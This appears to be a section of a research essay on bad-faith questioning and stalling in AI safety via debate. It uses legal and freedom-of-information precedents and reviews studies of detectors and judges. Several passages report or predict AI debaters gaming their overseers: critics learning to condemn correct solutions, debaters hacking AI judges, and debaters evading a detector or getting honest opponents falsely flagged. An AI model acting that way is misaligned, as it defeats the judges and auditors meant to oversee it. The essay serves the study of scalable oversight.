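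Rule 611(a) doesn't define harassment or set a maximum number of questions. The committee that drafted it thought detailed rules "neither desirable nor feasible", according to its note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), and left the responsibility with the judge. According to a document from US Courts, the federal judiciary's website, judges appear to invoke the rule whenever no other rule covers a question of evidence, and some of these uses may go beyond its wording. A judge can consider a lawyer's motive under this rule but doesn't have to, since a pointless question wastes the same amount of time whatever the motive.

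Lawyers also need a good-faith basis for a damaging question. A lawyer who asks "Weren't you arrested for fraud?" must have a real reason to think it happened, because the jury may remember the suggestion even if the witness says no. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court approved a question about a defendant's decades-old arrest, partly because the trial judge had first checked, out of the jury's hearing, that the arrest took place. Good faith here means having a factual basis for the question, so a lawyer who despises the witness may still ask it if the arrest record supports it.

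This rule would transfer quite well to AI debate. A critic who asks why the proposer dropped a minus sign would have to quote the line that contained it. The rule would not restrict the critic who asked whether a single night in hospital counts as a relapse, since that question doesn't suggest anything damaging.

A lawyer can object that a repeated question has already been "asked and answered". The US Federal Rules of Evidence don't contain the phrase, and judges generally base the objection on their power to stop lawyers wasting time. The questioner's motive is irrelevant, but the judge has to decide whether the witness answered. The objection wouldn't have applied when Jeremy Paxman repeatedly asked Michael Howard the same question, because Howard hadn't answered it.

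Numerical limits apply mostly before trial, when each side can send the other written questions and examine witnesses under oath in sessions called depositions. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure normally allow a party to send each other party 25 written questions, counting separate subparts. Each side can take ten depositions, each limited to one day of seven hours. In the earlier example where every reason has two premises, 25 questions would cover every statement down to depth 3 but not depth 4.

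These limits apply whatever the questioner's motive, but some of the rules around them take motive into account. A lawyer who signs a set of written questions certifies that they have no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay. A judge can also end a deposition if the questioner conducts it in bad faith *or* in a way that unreasonably annoys, embarrasses or oppresses the witness. The witness therefore doesn't have to prove what the lawyer intended, much as in the "purpose or effect" definition of harassment that Claeys adopts. The judge can also raise the numerical limits if a lawyer explains why a complicated case needs more questions.

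### Vexatious requests for information

In the UK, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public authority for information it holds. Section 14(1) allows the authority to refuse a "vexatious" request, but the Act doesn't define the word.

The leading case began in 2010, when a Mr Dransfield asked Devon County Council about the lightning protection on a pedestrian bridge. The request was precise and polite, but the council refused it because of its history with him. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, says in its guidance *Does the value and purpose of the request justify its impact?* that he had made 11 requests in five years, along with a great deal of follow-up correspondence. Three of his four subjects were lightning protection systems.

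The Commissioner sided with the council, and a first tribunal sided with Dransfield. In the Upper Tribunal's *Dransfield v Information Commissioner* (2013), the council won again. The tribunal described a vexatious request as a "manifestly unjustified, inappropriate or improper use of a formal procedure", and named four things to consider:

- the burden on the authority and its staff
- the requester's motive
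- the value or serious purpose of the request
- any harassment or distress to staff

Dransfield appealed, arguing that earlier requests should count against a new one only if they "infected" it. Panopticon's *Vexed by Vexatiousness?* (2015), barrister Christopher Knight's account of the ruling, explains that the Court of Appeal refused to read any such limit into the Act. Past requests can help explain the present one, so a harmless-looking question can be vexatious because of what came before it.

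The court did change the emphasis. Lady Justice Arden first asked whether there was any reasonable foundation for thinking that the information would be valuable to the requester or the public. She treated motive as evidence, and even a vengeful request could stand if it sought important information that the public ought to have. She also said that the desire to protect public resources can't lower the high standard for calling a request vexatious. Knight thought that in practice this left everyone "more or less where we were". A request can still fail even if the information has some value, because the public interest is not a trump card, as Panopticon's *Dransfield revisited* puts it.

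Unlike the functional definition of bad faith, Arden's starting point depends on what somebody could reasonably expect *before* hearing the answer. By this standard, a critic who checks a doubtful step and finds it sound has done nothing wrong, even if the proposer lost space by replying.

The Commissioner's current guidance asks authorities to consider whether a reasonable person would think the request's value justified its impact. ICO's *What does section 14(1) of FOIA say?* calls this a high hurdle and tells authorities to judge the request, not the person who made it. They can't refuse a new request solely because they found earlier requests from the same person vexatious. They must also consider whether their own mistakes led to the request. The ICO expects to see a log of the main events, and an authority can't rely on anything that happened after its deadline for replying.

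Authorities also need evidence of the burden they claim. In a 2026 case summarised in Tozers' *When ‘Vexatious’ Goes Too Far*, a couple complained about their child's school and then asked for records of how the trust that runs it had reviewed the complaint. The trust called this part of a "sprawling and persistent campaign", and the Commissioner agreed. A tribunal overturned the decision because the request was narrow and had a serious purpose, and the trust hadn't shown that answering would strain its staff disproportionately.

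In May 2026 the Commissioner also published guidance on requests written with AI, as requests to government reached record highs (Markson, 2026, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*). According to ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, such requests can be very long and repetitive, but using AI doesn't make them invalid. Authorities may refuse them on much the same grounds as before, for example if somebody repeatedly asks for substantially similar information. The existing test still works for these requests because it never depended on how much effort the questioner put in.

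### The Sheffield street trees

In 2012, Sheffield City Council signed a 25-year contract with the company Amey to repair the city's roads. The work included felling and replacing street trees, many of them healthy, and residents campaigned against it.

One of them was Paul Selby, a government analyst who answered information requests in his day job. In January 2017 the council replied to sixteen numbered questions from him, which Save Sheffield Trees' *Freedom of Information (FoI) requests* reproduces with his comments. He had heard that the contract allowed Amey to replace between 50% and 75% of the city's street trees, and asked whether this was a target. The council replied that neither it nor Amey used a target, and that it expected to replace 9,000 to 10,000 trees. He had sent more questions by April.

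*Sheffield Street Trees Inquiry* (Lowcock, 2023) confirmed six years later that the contract contained a figure of 17,500 trees, half of the city's 35,000. The council had "strenuously denied" for years that it ever intended to replace that many. Lowcock didn't find the council's evidence persuasive, and believed that without the campaign the programme would have been on track to replace all 17,500.

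The council answered Selby's question, but suppose it had called the question vexatious. The four considerations would have looked roughly like this in 2017.

| Consideration | For refusing | For answering |
|---|---|---|
| Burden | Sixteen questions at once, amid a flood of requests from other people | Somebody only had to look in the contract |
| Motive | He wanted material for a campaign | He also wanted to know whether what he had heard was true |
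| Value | The council said there was no target | If there was one, the council was misinforming the city |
| Harassment | More questions were likely to follow | The questions were polite and specific |

The case depends on the value of the question, which depends on whether the council was telling the truth. Anyone who trusted the council would have thought a second request on the subject pointless. Even Selby partly believed the answer, though his question was better than his interpretation of the reply. He commented that the council was probably right to say it hadn't set a target, and suspected that Amey had an internal one.

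Other campaigners in the dispute had mixed results. In ICO's *Sheffield City Council* (2017), the council first denied holding information about which trees its contractor had selected for flexible paving. The Commissioner found that the contractor held it on the council's behalf. The council then called the request manifestly unreasonable, the equivalent of "vexatious" for environmental information. Save Sheffield Trees reproduces the decision rejecting that claim.

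ICO's *Sheffield City Council* (2018) concerned a man who requested all the unpublished and blacked-out parts of the contract. The Commissioner accepted that the council could refuse because the job was too large, but found that it had broken the rules by not helping him make a smaller request. A similar duty could be useful in AI debate, where a proposer that refuses a question as too broad could be required to state a narrower one it would answer.

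People who had been right about the trees were still not entitled to unlimited answers. Two months after the inquiry reported, ICO's *Sheffield City Council* (2023) upheld the council's refusal of another request about the felling, although the council had taken too long to review that refusal.

### A disputed medical trial

The Sheffield case is fairly easy to judge in hindsight because an inquiry found the figure. The requests about the PACE trial are harder. The trial compared treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, and many patients disputed its 2011 conclusion that cognitive behaviour therapy and graded exercise worked better than the alternatives.

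According to ICO's *Decision notice* (2016), a man asked Queen Mary University of London in 2015 for the averages and standard deviations behind a published graph from a trial, because the graph was too small to read accurately. He had never sent the university an information request before. The university, the trial's main sponsor, conceded that the figures might be easy to produce, but refused because it had already received 37 requests about the trial, containing more than 160 separate questions. It considered him part of a hostile campaign and cited a patient forum moderator who had called such requests "our best weapon". The Commissioner agreed with the university.

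Five months later, a tribunal ordered Queen Mary University of London to release anonymised patient data to a different requester, Alem Matthees. Retraction Watch's *UK tribunal orders release of data from controversial chronic fatigue syndrome study* (2016) also reports that a US government health agency had recently downgraded its conclusions about both therapies. The university pointed out that the tribunal was split two to one, and said it had wanted to share the data only under controlled and confidential conditions.

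The First-tier Tribunal (2019) then dismissed an appeal by John Peters, a polite requester who had made seven substantial requests in under two years. The university had spent days reviewing and redacting one set of minutes for him. It sent them on a Friday, and the following Monday he asked for two more sets, hoping they would explain why the researchers had changed the thresholds for measuring patients' outcomes. Both a staller and a careful investigator who had read the first set would make such a request.

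The Commissioner argued that if the trial had already been discredited, as Peters maintained, the minutes couldn't add much to what the public knew. Peters replied that a failure on that scale was the reason to publish them. The Commissioner's argument about the burden of finding and redacting the minutes was more convincing, especially since a key investigator had retired. But her argument about value implies that there is less reason to answer a critic's questions as the case against the trial gets stronger.

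### Timed questions and closing speeches

Debate contests solve the problem of stalling much more simply, with time limits. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 proposal by a former high school debater, describes the rules of American policy debate. Two teams of two argue for and against a resolution. Each speaker gives an opening speech, called a constructive, and later a rebuttal. In high school contests, constructives last eight minutes and rebuttals five. After each constructive, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes.

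Questioning takes up 12 of the 64 minutes of speeches and cross-examination. This time is separate from the speeches, so a pointless question uses up only the questioner's own time, as in the cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues designed. But an answerer can evade questions by talking until the three minutes run out.

Speakers may not introduce new arguments in their rebuttals, and judges know to ignore any that appear. The side defending the resolution also speaks last. The proposal recommends these rules because researchers had seen AI critics save their best objection for the final turn. It also suggests letting each AI debater specialise in one role and rerunning debates with the sides swapped.

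Two experienced debaters who now work on AI debate replied that human contests are more useful as a warning. David Africa, who has won a major international tournament, said that debaters misuse buzzwords such as "structural reasons" and speak very fast because judges reward it. He added that something similar seemed to happen in a few experiments with AI debaters. Ethan Elasky, a highly ranked debater in high school, said that the most competitive formats have degenerated into games with almost no rules except the two sides, the speech times and the announced resolution, which often nobody debates.

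Elasky also objected on theoretical grounds that human debaters have to present their whole case in the opening speech, while AI debate is supposed to explore arguments too large for anyone to write out. Requiring a full case at the start would limit debate to the complexity class MA, roughly the problems a judge can settle by quickly checking one written proof with the help of random choices. He granted that the first practical debates might look like this anyway.

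The former debater replied that flaws in a set of rules are often a reason to refine them. This is reasonable, and Elasky himself suggested a refinement. In a free-text debate, each argument would have to appear in a debater's first speech or respond directly to something new. The July critics could then no longer agree with a solution and then attack it in their last turn. But a critic who found the flaw in a long argument only near the end of the debate could not raise it. Neither side offered measurements, so it is unclear how much such a rule would help.

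The warning about gaming is probably more important. The proposal describes debaters reading at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments, and raises the question of whether models with a token limit would start writing in a compressed, inhuman language. A time limit prevents one kind of stalling but rewards debaters for making more points than the other side can answer.

### What an AI judge would lack

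Rule 611 and the Dransfield test are more like each other than like a fixed time limit. Both give the decision-maker discretion to weigh the burden of the questions against what they are likely to reveal, over the whole history of the exchange. Even the numerical limits in civil cases depend on discretion, because a judge can raise them. Debate contests can manage with fixed times partly because a wrong result has few consequences.

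An AI judge could assess the burden of questioning well. It can read a long transcript in seconds, count how many words each question has taken up, and keep the kind of log that the Commissioner expects. Judging the value of a question is much harder. To know whether a question about deleted log entries is worth answering, the judge needs some idea of whether anyone might have deleted them, and it can only get that from parties who are trying to win.

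Human decision-makers often don't know the subject either, but they have ways to find out. A trial judge can call a lawyer aside and ask for the basis of a question, and a lawyer who lies risks professional discipline. The Commissioner can investigate, and doing so uncovered the paving information after the council had denied holding it. A losing party can appeal, and the outcome of Dransfield's case changed at nearly every stage.

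These protections still fail when the answerer controls the evidence. In Sheffield, the council published its own edited version of the contractor's tree strategy. Local Government Lawyer's *Sheffield apologises for producing document that misled courts* reports the inquiry's finding that this misled the public, an independent panel on the trees and the High Court. Lowcock could correct the record because the council agreed to hand over every relevant document it held. An AI judge that sees only the debate can be misled in the same way as the High Court. Developers could reduce this risk by letting the judge read the underlying files, but only for questions where such files exist and the judge can understand them.

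Discretion also works better when the person exercising it can learn. A trial judge who falls for a trick once may recognise it the next time, and tribunals can correct a test that authorities have started to abuse. The judge in the Google DeepMind study received no training, while the debaters did. Such a judge would exercise discretion the same way in every debate, so the critic could learn over the whole training run what the judge overlooks.

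## Whether judges and models can recognise bad-faith questioning

A judge who never learns from earlier debates could get help from a detector, a person or model that reads the debate and reports when one side's questions look like bad faith. The detector could do any of three tasks. The simplest is to label the type of move, such as a demand for reasons or a yes-or-no question. A harder one is to label the question's function, such as seeking information or making a point. The hardest is to infer a strategy from the whole transcript. Catching the staller in the patch debate requires this third task, because each of the staller's questions was proper on its own.

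None of the studies discussed here tests bad-faith questioning in AI debate directly. They cover political argument, courtroom testimony, detective stories and coding problems, so they give only a rough idea of how hard each task is. Many also used models from 2024 or 2025, and current models would probably do better.

### Labelling the move

Robinson and colleagues' PERSUASIO system, which runs debates under Prakken's rules, uses a language model to label every sentence as one of the six moves. The labels determine how the commitment stores change, so they need to be accurate. The researchers tested three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) on 60 hand-labelled sentences, ten for each move. The models scored about 0.60 to 0.62 on macro-F1, which weights all six moves equally and equals 1 when every label is right.

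Much of GPT-4o's difficulty came from the two moves that are questions, "why" and "question". When the researchers left out the "why" sentences, its score rose to about 0.77. Leaving out the "question" sentences instead helped nearly as much. Removing both brought no further gain, which suggests that the model had mainly been confusing them with each other, and that the improvement didn't come just from having fewer categories.

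The instructions may have contributed to this. The model had to label demands for justification as "why", but it also had to label any sentence containing the word "why" as "why" and other questions as "question". "What evidence do you have?" fits both labels, since it demands justification but doesn't contain the word "why".

A detector would have problems if it confused yes-or-no questions with open questions, because they call for different answers. If it classifies "What evidence do you have that the import uses the lock?" as a yes-or-no question, a proposer who replies with the evidence will appear to have dodged it.

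The 192 debates were about the role of government in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and nine versions of the three models. A debater lost by accepting the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Separately, crowdworkers chose the more persuasive speaker in each of 1,386 pairs of short excerpts.

The two rankings differed greatly. The nine model versions took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness. In the ranking by formal wins, a student came first and students held five of the top ten places. That student came fifteenth for perceived persuasiveness. The version of GPT-4o that people found most persuasive came thirteenth in the formal ranking. Individual crowdworkers agreed with each other only slightly (0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although the combined ranking was similar across most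 groups of annotators.

The formal ranking is weak evidence that formal rules can detect rhetoric that fools people, because each model judged its own defeat. A model lost only if it reported conceding or retracting its claim, and any debate that reached 40 turns without a result was a draw. The ranking therefore partly measures how willing a debater is to give in, and a debater that stalled would do quite well. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing the results with those of a neutral adjudicator.

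PERSUASIO also isn't a natural test of how models use questions, because the prompts ranked questions and challenges as less persuasive than claims.

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, came across excessive questioning by accident. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of rules for educational debate derived from Mackenzie's system. In early tests, the model sometimes challenged every statement the other person made, point by point. The researchers fixed this by limiting the number of questions and adding rules about when to concede.

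Nobody had trained this model to stall. It seems to have made a habit of challenging almost anything because it was allowed to, much like the confused critic who exhausts the proposer without meaning to. A detector that counted challenges would have flagged it. Under the functional definition of bad faith, that might have been correct if the questions had won it any debates.

The final collection contained 51 debates, most of them between a person and a model. Five professional annotators scored the arguments on criteria such as giving reasons and dealing with counterarguments. The annotators agreed very well on these criteria (0.86) but much less on who had won (0.41). Four other models then scored the same debates. Their agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6 depending on the model and the criterion, and even the best average was only about 0.3.

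The models' most worrying mistake was to report that an argument gave no reasons when the annotators had found some. A judge who makes this mistake will side with a critic who keeps demanding reasons, however many the proposer gives.

De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models don't understand the debates. This seems too strong, since a model's ratings may also differ from people's if it uses the rating scale differently. But a detector has to give the labels its users expect, so the difference is a problem whatever causes it.

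### Labelling what a question is for

*The Keystone Role Played by Questions in Debate* (Kikteva, Gorska and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of question types covered here. It uses QT30, a set of transcripts from 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which members of the public question a panel of politicians and commentators. The study found 1,671 questions: 1,201 pure questions, which seek information or an opinion; 246 assertive questions, which state something and ask for confirmation; and 224 rhetorical questions, which express an opinion in the form of a question. The 38 student annotators reached moderate agreement (0.56) on the analysis as a whole.

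These labels roughly distinguish real requests for information from disguised attacks. They can also be used to check whether unanswered questions are a sign of evasion. The annotators recorded what happened after each pure question.

| What followed a pure question | Share |
|---|---|
| The next speaker ignored it | 11% |
| Someone reacted but didn't address its content | 32% |
| Someone addressed its content without answering | 18% |
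| Someone answered it | 39% |

Most information-seeking questions on the programme therefore got no answer. Some panellists were surely being evasive, but a detector that treated every unanswered question as an evasion would flag most exchanges. A missing answer also doesn't show that the question was bad.

Even the label "answered" can be misleading. In one exchange, the presenter asked a government minister whether the UK should do more to find a lasting solution to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. He replied that it should and already was, then described past diplomacy. The annotation counts this as an answer, but the presenter apparently wanted to know about the future, so she pointed out that there was no peace process and asked a more specific question. Kikteva and colleagues note that the presenter often had to rephrase questions that panellists had avoided, so repetition in this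 setting is often evidence that the answerer is being evasive.

Open challenges are very rare in such programmes, making up 0.3% of all moves in QT30 according to a contribution to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022). The contribution explains that opposition in question-and-answer sessions often leaves no formal trace, even though a human reader would usually notice the conflict. In its own collection, more than 71% of questions had a preface that justified asking them or supported one of their premises. A detector could treat a missing preface as mildly suspicious, but someone who is stalling can add one in a few words.

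Annotators of ordinary conversation have similar difficulties. *Toward Dialogue Modeling* (2019) describes a scheme for labelling types of questions, on which annotators reached an agreement of just over 0.6. Some of their disagreements concerned phatic questions, which people ask to be sociable rather than to learn something. Telling these apart from other questions sometimes required subtle judgements about context. Detecting stalling poses much the same problem, because it also requires recognising questions whose answers the questioner doesn't need.

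Other researchers have tried to label whether a question is any good. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected about 5,000 questions about 220 short pieces of real argument, on subjects from politics to airline policy. Journalists and fact-checkers sorted the questions into three groups:

- **Useful:** the answer could challenge one of the arguments in the text (61% of the questions).
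- **Unhelpful:** the question is valid but unlikely to challenge any of them (23%).
- **Invalid:** the question can't challenge any of them, for example because it rests on bad reasoning, has nothing to do with the text or is so general that it would fit any text (16%).

After three rounds of improving the guidelines, agreement between two annotators reached 0.54. When the researchers asked models to assign the labels directly, no model's agreement with people exceeded 0.1, and examples, fine-tuning and changes to the prompt barely helped. The models did much better when they could compare a new question with a list of questions that people had already labelled, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaching 0.57. This method is useful for scoring a benchmark, but nobody has a list of labelled questions for a debate that has just taken place.

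Even with better models, however, these labels wouldn't match bad faith. The complaint that a solution is "not a complete proof" would rightly count as invalid if phrased as a question, because it could be made about almost any solution. But the guidelines also count a question as invalid if it introduces a concept that isn't in the text. That could include the honest critic's question in the patch debate, which exposed the flaw by asking about a nightly import the proposer had never mentioned. The staller's question about deleted log entries might count as useful, since a bad answer would have undermined the argument. The label depends on what an answer could reveal and doesn't account for the space that answers take up, which is how stalling does harm.

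A developer could also generate examples of bad-faith questioning and train a classifier on them. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) did something similar for debating styles in general in *Beyond Linear Steering*. They used a small OpenAI model to compile DebateMix, a set of questions that models can answer in ten rhetorical styles, and trained classifiers to recognise the styles from a model's internal activity as it writes. They wanted to control the style, but the same method could help detect it. But a model told to shift the burden of proof will probably do so in an obvious way, and a critic that has learned to do it by winning thousands of debates may write quite differently.

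### Following a strategy through a transcript

Lawyers provide better examples of questioning with a hidden plan, because they plan their questions in advance and face an unwilling witness. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) uses 3,325 question-and-answer pairs from cross-examinations in three famous American trials, including O.J. Simpson's. Annotators rated a subset of the exchanges, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate how much each turn helped or hurt the speaker. They kept a running total, on the principle that each commitment brings possible gains and losses.

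In another cross-examination, a lawyer asks a flight attendant whether she falsified an incident report. She replies that, to her knowledge, a colleague once "corrected" one. The answer helps her for the moment because it suggests that she didn't falsify the report herself, but it may count against her later if other evidence contradicts it. GPT-4o identified the answer as a deflection and judged that it had hurt her.

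Larger models generally agreed more with the annotators, especially about what helped a speaker. Models trained to reason at length often did worse, particularly at recognising what hurt a speaker. They tended to overcomplicate matters and struggled with speakers who contradicted themselves. This is discouraging because recognising contradictions is one of an AI judge's most important tasks, although the researchers call their evaluation preliminary.

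Another exchange in the collection shows why a detector has to read several turns together. The prosecutor asks an expert on police coercion how many states and how many courts have refused to accept him as an expert. The witness says no state ever has. The prosecutor asks again, "How many courts?", and the witness then mentions a case in which a court rejected a line of testimony connected with his.

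In context, the prosecutor's "How many courts?" is an excellent question, because the witness had answered only half of his previous one. A detector that looked for repetition or hostility would still flag it, because the prosecutor is repeating a question he has just asked and is openly trying to discredit the witness.

The courtroom study also addresses an easier problem than the one in AI debate. Zheng and colleagues assume that the lawyer and the witness have opposing goals and measure how well each turn serves those goals, without trying to separate fair tactics from unfair ones. Two AI debaters also have opposing goals, so knowing that a critic's questions are effective doesn't tell us whether they were asked in bad faith.

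### Whether judges notice manipulation

Judges would not need a detector if they noticed unfair tactics unaided. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 369 people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each person read a debate between two AIs about who was guilty in a detective story, then chose a suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, by making them longer, adding professional-sounding jargon, including a logical fallacy or arranging the information so that early impressions would dominate.

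These changes shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually statistically significant. The average may overstate the effect of a typical manipulation attempt, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge.

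After giving their verdicts, only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side, and only 11% identified the tactic. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them. But they answered the questions about bias after choosing a suspect, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

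None of the four tactics involves questions, although padding resembles stalling in relying on volume. Stalling may be harder to notice, since the damage is what the other side had no room to write. A reader can spot an overlong paragraph more easily than an explanation that is missing because the proposer spent its space on definitions.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a different weakness in AI judges. In its experiments, weaker models judged debates between stronger models from the same family on coding, logic and mathematics problems. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. The table shows the judge's recall, roughly how often it reached the right verdict, for three of the debater-judge pairs.

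| Debater and judge | Judge's recall when the critic was right | When the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 88% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 78% | 52% |

Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains part of the difference. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges mostly just accepted the critic's opinion, although the prompt told them to check the solution themselves. The weakest judges summarised the arguments without testing them. Letting the two sides reply to each other added almost nothing.

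These critics were not rewarded for misleading anyone. A judge who follows an honest critic this closely would presumably follow a dishonest one too. A right of reply wouldn't help much if the judge doesn't weigh the reply.

Using several judges might help, depending on who they are. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups of people, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Combining votes from copies of one AI model did not significantly improve accuracy. Discussion among three copies was sometimes harmful, because a lone correct judge gave up its answer more often than a lone incorrect one. In panels of different models, the lone incorrect judge gave up its answer more often. A panel of detectors would therefore probably work better if its members came from different developers.

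Researchers could test directly whether people and models recognise bad-faith questioning, using debates about problems with known solutions. They would first rerun the debates to find which questions met the functional definition of bad faith, then check whether people and models pick out the same questions from the original transcripts. This would take a lot of computation, because each debate must be repeated many times.

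### Half of the accused are innocent

Even an accurate detector would make many false accusations if bad faith is uncommon. Suppose 10% of questioners are in bad faith, and the detector flags 90% of them and 10% of honest questioners. Among 1,000 questioners, it would flag 90 of the 100 in bad faith and 90 of the 900 honest ones, so half of the people it flags would be honest.

In general, if *b* is the share of questioners in bad faith, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged questioners who really are in bad faith is

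*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With the same detector, the result depends heavily on *b*.

| Questioners in bad faith | Flagged out of 1,000 | Share of those flagged who are in bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 8% |
| 10% | 180 | 50% |
| 30% | 340 | 79% |
| 50% | 500 | 90% |

These error rates are also optimistic, given how poorly people and models have done on the easier tasks. If 10% of questioners were in bad faith, and the detector caught 60% of them but wrongly flagged 20% of honest questioners, three quarters of those flagged would be honest. A detector that catches 90% of bad-faith questioners would have to wrongly flag only about 1% of honest ones for nine out of ten flags to be correct.

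Nobody knows what *b* is in AI debate, and it probably doesn't stay the same for long. The critics in the July training experiment learned to condemn right and wrong solutions alike, so the share of bad-faith behaviour rose during a single run. *b* also depends on the protocol. If questions put no burden on the answerer, as in the cross-examination rules that Barnes and colleagues designed, stalling gains very little and bad faith in the functional sense becomes rare. Most of the detector's flags would then be false alarms. Developers who improve a protocol should therefore expect to need the detector less and to trust its flags less.

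A second detector could help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In the original example, both would flag 81 of the 100 bad-faith questioners but only 9 of the 900 honest ones, so 90% of the questioners flagged twice would be acting in bad faith. But two models trained on similar data will tend to make the same mistakes. Both would probably flag an honest critic who repeats a question because the answer was evasive.

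### What happens when a detector affects the reward

A developer might try to train out bad faith by deducting points whenever the detector flags a debater. Debaters would then learn to avoid flags, which they could do without asking fair questions. Rewording questions and making trivial concessions, which let a debater stall without breaking formal rules, would also remove cues that a detector might rely on, while giving the answerer no more room to respond.

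In the example with 1,000 questioners, suppose training reduces the detection rate from 90% to 10% while the false-alarm rate stays at 10%. The detector then flags honest and dishonest questioners at the same rate, so a flag carries no information. If the detection rate falls to 5%, only about 5% of flagged questioners are in bad faith, and a flag is weak evidence of honesty. The developer sees fewer flags and may conclude that the training worked.

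Honest debaters may also learn from the same penalty to avoid questions that look suspicious, including some of their best ones. A prosecutor who lost points for repetition might have stopped when the expert said that no *state* had ever rejected him, even though that answer left open whether anyone else had. The penalty could discourage good questions without stopping the more skilful stallers.

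Debaters may also learn to get their opponents flagged, since under a zero-sum reward the proposer gains any points the critic loses. A proposer's complaint about sealioning might sway a detector that reads the transcript, just as it might sway a judge. The proposer could also give half an answer to each question, so that an honest critic has to ask again and looks repetitive. If the detector then flagged the critic, it would reward the proposer for evading questions.

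None of the studies discussed here trained debaters against a detector of bad-faith questioning, so these are predictions. But debaters have already learned to exploit judges. Carro and colleagues mention earlier work in which debaters learned to hack an AI judge even as training improved their mathematics. In the Google DeepMind runs without a critic, the proposer learned to imitate an approving judge. Like an AI judge, a detector is a model that reads text and produces a score, so there is little reason to expect it to be harder to fool.

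Developers could penalise false accusations as well, but somebody would have to recognise them, which is the same difficulty that arises with spurious critiques.

Penalties for invented quotations or false presuppositions are reasonable if the checks are reliable, because the easiest way for a debater to avoid the penalties is to stop using either. It is risky to penalise features that only tend to accompany bad faith, such as a large number of questions or a suspicious tone, because a debater can change these and still question in bad faith.

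### Telling an auditor or a judge

A detector whose flags are wrong half the time can still be useful to an auditor, someone who examines debates after they finish and doesn't set the rewards. In the example, the auditor would read 180 transcripts instead of 1,000 and find 90 of the 100 cases of bad faith. A false alarm would waste some reading time, but no honest debater would lose points. The auditor could also rerun a suspicious debate with more room for answers, which would be impractical for every debate. Because the flags don't affect the reward, debaters have no direct incentive to hide from the detector.

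Showing the flags to the judge during training is risky because the verdict is the debaters' reward. A flag that changes the verdict also changes the reward, so the debaters would still learn to avoid the detector's cues, though more slowly than if each flag directly reduced their reward. Showing flags to the judge makes more sense when nobody is training on the result, for example when a person reads a debate to decide what to believe.

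Even then, a warning might make the judge distrust both sides. De Wynter and Yuan played recordings of their debates to three groups of five listeners. In the group that didn't know AI was involved, 62% reported changing their minds, compared with about 34% in each group that knew at least one speaker was an AI. The groups were very small, but the result suggests that a general warning makes people harder to persuade, even by the honest side.

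A specific warning is probably better, such as "The critic has asked four questions about the logs, and the proposer has not yet explained the lock." The judge can check this, whereas "This debater may be arguing in bad faith" raises a suspicion that the judge has no way to check. The specific warning also makes no accusation, so it does less harm if the critic's questions turn out to be fair. The judge could respond by giving the proposer more space to explain the lock, without deciding whether the critic was stalling.

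Auditing can still favour debaters that avoid the detector, much as a penalty would, if a developer trains several versions of a debater and keeps the one with the fewest flags. The effect is weaker because a developer makes only a handful of such choices, while a training run involves many thousands of rewards. Developers could keep a second detector that they never use to choose between versions, and occasionally check whether the two detectors still agree.
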